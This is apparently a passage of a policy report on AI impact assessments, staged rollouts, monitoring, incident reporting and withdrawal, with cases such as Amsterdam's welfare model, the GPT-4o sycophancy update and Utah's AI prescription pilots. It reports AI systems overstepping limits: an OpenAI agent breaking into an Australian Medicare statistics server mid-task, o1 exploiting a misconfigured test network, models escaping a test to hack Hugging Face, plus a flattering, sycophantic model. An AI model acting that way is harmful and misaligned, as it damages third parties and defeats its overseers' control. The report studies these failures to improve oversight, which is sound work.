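Individual cases show that assessment can stop a deployment. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described one such case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam built a system to flag welfare applications that might need investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted its training data, which reduced the bias in their tests. The city then tried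 the system on about 1,600 real applications. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it performed no better than the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam abandoned the system in November 2023.

The developers wrongly predicted that they had largely fixed the bias, but the assessment as a whole worked because the city had planned a limited trial and was willing to accept a bad result. If the city had relied on the laboratory tests alone, it would have deployed the system.

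OpenAI seems to have made a similar decision about a much larger system. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage by 15 news outlets, reports that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over researchers' safety concerns. Nobody can measure how much harm this prevented, because the public never used the model.

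The best comparative evidence concerns systems that were already on sale. In 2018, researchers published an audit of three companies' software for classifying people in photographs as men or women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

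| Company | In the first audit | In the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released better versions. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, still had error rates close to those the other three had started with. The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows the earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, and those two companies might have been improving too. The comparison also shows the effect of publishing a specific, embarrassing number, which few impact assessments contain.

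### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Failures can show what an assessment missed. There are three main possibilities, each with a different remedy. If nobody thought of the hazard, the remedy is a wider search for hazards. If assessors knew of it but did not measure it, they need a new test. If they measured it and someone decided to go ahead anyway, the remedy is to change who decides.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

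The company had tested the update in several ways:

- Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics and coding, and its general usefulness and personality in conversation. The results looked good.
- Safety tests checked whether it would help people who wanted to do harm, and how it answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small share of users tried the new version in a trial, and they seemed to like it.
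- Experienced testers talked with the model at length. Some said that its behaviour felt "slightly" off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models already prohibited it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had shown in October 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to flatter.

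Despite a vague warning, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial results were less independent of the training than they seemed, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect that training has made it too eager to please them, and will probably count the fault as an improvement.

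The hazard was therefore foreseen but not measured. OpenAI's managers did set aside a warning from their testers, but the testers had mostly complained about a change in tone and style, and none had explicitly reported sycophancy. If a test had shown that the new version agreed with users' false claims twice as often as the old one, the managers' decision would have been much harder to justify.

In response to the public failure, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even if its test metrics looked good. The assessment should already have led to these measures.

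### The Medicare breach of June 2026

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents from the Australian parliament, describes what an OpenAI agent did in the early hours of 19 June 2026 while working on a task about medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

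OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar early statement from the prime minister. The more serious problem was how long the breach went unnoticed. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, following a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the agency that runs the site.

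Most assessments would not have covered this agent, because OpenAI had not released it. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so OpenAI would have learned little about it from assessing those models.

It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI assessed the risk of this run beforehand. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models that reached a "high" level of dangerous ability, but required them during development only at the next level, "critical". If that rule still applied in June 2026, a model could be good enough at hacking to need safeguards before release but not during training.

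OpenAI had known for some time that an agent might break out of its task. Its September 2024 report on the o1 model described a hacking test in which a fault kept the target from starting. The model searched the test network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to get the answer. No outsider was affected, but as in the Medicare case, the model met an obstacle and got around it in a way nobody had intended.

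The Medicare breach is therefore best classified as foreseen but unmeasured. This classification is less certain than the one for GPT-4o because the relevant internal records are not public. They might show that staff had flagged this exact risk and someone had accepted it.

| | GPT-4o update | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier sign of the hazard | Research from 2023 and OpenAI's own rules | The o1 test in 2024 |
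| What was missing | A test for sycophancy | Monitoring that recognised a break-in during the run |
| Warning before the harm | Some testers felt that the model was off | None made public |
| How the problem came to light | Users noticed within days | A review of old records, weeks later |
| Classification | Foreseen but unmeasured | Probably foreseen but unmeasured |

In both cases, people already knew about the hazard but had not turned it into something that staff measured and that could stop the work. A longer list of hazards would therefore not have helped much. But two well-known failures can't show how common this problem is, and warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight.

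Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that beyond the Medicare breach, the company rated two further incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The research protections include sealed-off environments for models and extend the company's attention to the stage at which the Medicare breach occurred.

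### Assessments as paperwork

The main criticism of impact assessments is that they become a routine for approving decisions managers have already made. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that this happened to environmental impact statements. In their account, officials could evaluate effects only piece by piece, and the statements came to justify a project's impacts instead of holding anyone responsible for them.

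Mehta and colleagues see the same fault in Canada's questionnaire. For instance, officials can only answer yes or no to whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no room to explain. The mitigation questions cover whether a documented process exists for dealing with unexpected effects, but not the design details that might cause those effects. They think the form may work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp" that makes a system look safe when nobody has examined it properly.

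More writing doesn't necessarily solve this. China requires companies to write short answers describing their algorithms, the risks, and how they prevent those risks. Two scholars cited by Mehta and colleagues examined a partly public filing on how the social network Weibo ranks popular searches. They concluded that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

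A superficial impact assessment can be worse than none if it reassures people. When a patient asks whether the hospital's sorter is safe, "we completed an impact assessment" sounds persuasive even if a manager filled in the form in an afternoon. When staff see coworkers skip sections without consequences, as happened at the company that Nahar and colleagues observed, they also learn that the work doesn't matter.

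Defenders of assessments reply that weak rules cause these faults. They argue that publication, outside review and the power to refuse a system each make it harder to approve a bad one quietly.

Publishing assessments in detail gives outsiders information they can use. Kaye describes an unusually detailed analysis that the Canadian immigration department published alongside its assessment of a system that sorts work permit applications. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the assessments, and his colleagues learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. They would have learned much less from the final score alone. Knowing which facts matter can help a lawyer prepare an application or challenge a refusal.

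For American environmental impact statements, agencies had to respond formally to every public comment. According to Mehta and colleagues, this opened up decisions that officials used to make in private. Responding takes a lot of work, though, and one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

*Outside review* adds a second opinion. Canadian departments must publish an expert review, or a summary of it, for any system at impact level II or above before the system goes into use. Under the Government of Canada's guide, departments should prefer outside reviewers and avoid having two departments review each other's work. But reviewers mostly check documents and don't have to repeat the tests, and a department can reject their recommendations if it gives its reasons. The state's audit in New York shows that what a review finds depends heavily on who does it.

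The power to refuse makes an assessment's result matter, and European data protection authorities already have that power. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, recommends that authorities examine assessments under the EU AI Act before harm occurs. It also calls for funding so that the public can take part, and for ways to challenge an assessment's results.

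These three measures work best together because each has a weakness on its own. A department that must publish its assessment may write less in it, and an organisation that could lose a project over a bad result has more reason to choose favourable answers. An authority that can refuse a project therefore needs a reviewer who can see the system and its test results, not only the form. The reply to the critics is plausible and fits the cases above, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing harm under strong and weak rules.

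## Limiting harm from hazards found after deployment

Assessments miss some hazards and misjudge others, so assessors should plan for their own errors before launch. For each assumption behind the decision to deploy, they can write down a signal that would show it to be false and the action to take if that signal appears. In its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the UK government warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against. It also tells public bodies to have a clear response plan, which it says teams often overlook.

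### Assumptions, signals and actions

The hospital expects about 50 urgent messages a year to stay unnoticed in the routine pile, even after the nurses' check. Its plan might include these entries:

| Assumption | Signal that it is false | Action |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 urgent messages a year go unnoticed | A nurse rereads 2,000 random routine messages each month and finds three or more urgent ones | Nurses go back to reading every message in order of arrival |
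| Patients write much as they did in the test | The share of messages sorted as urgent changes by a fifth | Staff retest the sorter on recent messages |
| The sorter is the version the hospital tested | The developer announces an update | The hospital keeps the old version until the new one passes the same tests |

The hospital receives about 198,000 routine messages a year, so 50 unnoticed urgent ones would be about one in 4,000. If the assumption were true, the nurse would find one every two months on average, and would find three in a month by chance only about once in six years.

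If three in 2,000 messages are urgent ones that the sorter missed, it probably misses roughly 300 a year. If 5% of those end in serious harm, the sorter causes about 15 serious harms a year. The old system missed 120 urgent messages a year and caused six serious harms, so going back to full human reading is the right response.

This signal is slow. If the true number rose to 200 a year, it would take about three months on average before the nurse found three in a single month. About 50 urgent messages would go unnoticed in that time, and two or three patients would suffer serious harm. A larger sample would give an earlier warning but take more of the nurses' time.

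The sample can find urgent messages in the routine pile whatever the cause, whether that is patients' AI assistants, a faulty update or a problem nobody has imagined. A signal tied to one cause, such as an announced update, can give an earlier warning, but only of that cause.

### What each part of the plan can find

| Part | Unknown hazards it can reveal | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
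| Staged release | Problems common enough to appear among the first users | Days to months | Rare failures, slow harm, and attackers who arrive later |
| Monitoring | Problems that change something staff record | Minutes to months | Harm that leaves no trace in the records |
| Complaint channels | Problems that staff never thought to record | Days to months | Harm that people don't notice or don't connect with the system |
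| Incident reports | Patterns across several organisations | Weeks to years | Near misses and harm below the reporting threshold |
| Reassessment after a change | Hazards from a new model, tool or use | Before the change, if staff know about it | Changes that nobody announces |
| Withdrawal | Few, though harm that stops afterwards points to the system as the cause | Only after the system is off | Causes that other systems share |

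Withdrawing the system mainly limits harm that another safety measure has already revealed. The other measures also depend on each other. For example, a complaint about one late answer might lead the hospital to reread a week of messages and find 20 more late answers.

### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI can propose only treatments from a short list, all applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Anything else goes to a clinician. The short list limits how badly an error can hurt a patient.

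ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

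To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Finding no serious errors in samples of these sizes is fairly weak evidence that such errors are rare. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors after *n* patients without one is about 3/*n*.

| Patients without a serious error | Upper bound on the true rate | Serious errors at that rate among 10,000 patients |
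|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even these bounds are too favourable if the company counts only harm to patients. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription, so 100 unharmed patients show that the AI and the physicians are safe together. To learn about the AI alone, the company must also count the serious errors that the physicians caught. If the second stage ends at patient 500, the AI has issued prescriptions directly to only 400 people, which gives a bound of 0.75%.

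The first 100 prescriptions are also too few to test the agreement target precisely. If physicians agree with 95 of them, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The third stage can catch common errors but is slow to find rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% contain a particular error that patients don't notice. A monthly sample of 100 prescriptions has a 63% chance of including at least one with the error. Over three months the chance rises to 95%, but by then about 30 patients have received a faulty prescription. If the error affects one prescription in 1,000, the monthly chance falls to about 10%.

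Some hazards could go undetected in all three stages. If the AI mistook an early skin cancer for acne, a physician looking at the same photographs might make the same mistake, and the error might become clear only months later. The first patients may also be unusually healthy or comfortable with technology, so hazards that affect other patients might not appear.

The live trial can reveal problems that earlier tests could not. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Such tests can show whether the AI judges a photograph correctly, but not whether patients use a cream as directed. Nolla asks patients about their progress every week, which should quickly reveal common problems of this kind.

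### Results from an earlier pilot

Utah has allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still checked every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For 97% of them, either the first physician or a second one judged renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a clinician overly cautious.

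The company can use these results to adjust the system before patients depend on it. But they come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

The pilots require different levels of agreement between physicians and the AI. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions and can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would miss both that threshold and Nolla's. The comparison isn't exact, because the pilots cover different drugs and Doctronic's second reviewers often sided with the AI. Still, it shows why officials need to define "agreement" before they see the results.

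Developers also learn little about deliberate abuse from honest early users. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside red teamers found potential vulnerabilities. The office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### Monitoring and complaints

Automated monitoring can stop an action within seconds if it detects that the action is dangerous. Staff can also run new checks on old records, and may find a hazard that nobody was looking for at the time. OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare site this way, but only after almost eight weeks.

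Complaints can reveal problems that the organisation doesn't record. A patient might tell the hospital that the sorter's automatic replies frighten people, which a chart of waiting times wouldn't show. But patients who died can't complain, and others often can't tell that the sorter caused a delay.

Three months into the Doctronic pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who should have stopped taking a drug may not realise that the renewal was a mistake. Asking every patient about side effects, as Nolla plans to, is a better way to find such cases than waiting for complaints.

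### Incident reports in California and the EU

Incident reports allow a regulator to recognise a repeated failure that a single organisation might dismiss as a one-off. However, California and the EU have different reporting requirements.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general models with systemic risk and, once the rules apply, of high-risk systems |
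| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | For general models under the voluntary code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
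| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office for general models, and national authorities for high-risk systems |

The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does. If the hospital's sorter seriously harmed a patient, the EU's high-risk rules could require a report, but California's law would not normally cover it. Most of those EU rules do not start until December 2027. The EU code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

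California's definition excludes many warning signs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. According to the National Law Review, the definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. This is the main way a near miss could qualify.

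In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

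California's 15-day reporting deadline also doesn't address slow detection, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company that takes eight weeks to notice a breach can still report it on time. Members of the public can report incidents too, which could help when outsiders see the harm first.

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's law requires the state's emergency office to publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Singer and colleagues argue that the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The law requires only a short, plain description of the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. That suits an urgent first alert, but other developers would need more detail to prevent the same failure.

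### Reassessment after a change

The UK toolkit lists new data, model updates and changes in how people use a system as sources of unforeseen risk. New tools are another source.

Nolla's plans show why a change of use needs a fresh assessment. The pilot covers adults, but the company's medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is also exploring birth control prescriptions. If 500 adults use the acne service without a serious error, Nolla will still not have tested it on teenagers or for prescribing birth control. Each new group or drug should therefore begin at the first stage.

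The contract can require such a review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's permission to the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. These terms cover changes that the company plans, but not changes in who signs up or how users describe their skin.

### Withdrawal and its limits

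Someone needs the authority to switch a system off, and people may disagree about whether the evidence justifies doing so. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026), the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal met the standard of care. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy declined to suspend the pilot.

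The board learned of the pilot only after it went live. Officials have since set up a joint working group with the board, and some of its members helped develop the Nolla pilot. Agreeing in advance on what would justify a suspension should make such disputes easier to settle.

Nolla's agreement lasts only 12 months, so the permission ends unless officials extend it. A fixed end date puts the burden on the company to show that the service should continue, rather than on critics to show that it should stop.

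Withdrawing the sorter also requires a working alternative. If the hospital has cut the nurses' hours since launch, it can't immediately go back to having staff read everything. It could keep a reserve rota and switch the sorter off for one day a month to check that staff can still manage without it.

Monitoring and withdrawal work when an organisation can tolerate the harm done before someone notices and acts. Neither can replace prior assessment where harm is sudden or irreversible. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the first clear signal may be the outbreak, so the developer needs strong evidence about that risk before giving anyone outside access.

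When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers and keep their data private, and outside researchers can study it closely, which may expose some hazards sooner. But the developer can't monitor, correct or switch off other people's copies. If 20,000 people download the weights in a week and the developer discovers a serious danger on day eight, deleting the original files leaves all 20,000 copies in place.

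Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as an online service for some months. This would reveal problems in ordinary use while they can still withdraw it. It wouldn't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so testers would still have to try that before publication.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Finding hidden failures often means reading private material. If the hospital's nurse rereads 2,000 patient messages a month, or 24,000 a year, she will find about six missed urgent ones a year at the assumed rate, roughly one for every 4,000 messages she rereads.

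Nolla collects photographs of faces and family history. Its agreement with Utah forbids selling user data or sharing it with others, with exceptions such as pharmacies, technical suppliers and state-approved auditors. Individual records must be de-identified before outsiders use them to check the system. Photographs of faces are difficult to de-identify because cropping or blurring may remove details a physician needs to judge the treatment.

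When developers scan conversations for misuse, people who know that a company may read their questions might avoid asking about abuse, illness or crime, and some would lose help they need. Developers can reduce this harm by screening automatically first, letting few people see the flagged records and deleting them after a fixed period. However, nobody can search deleted records for a hazard discovered later.
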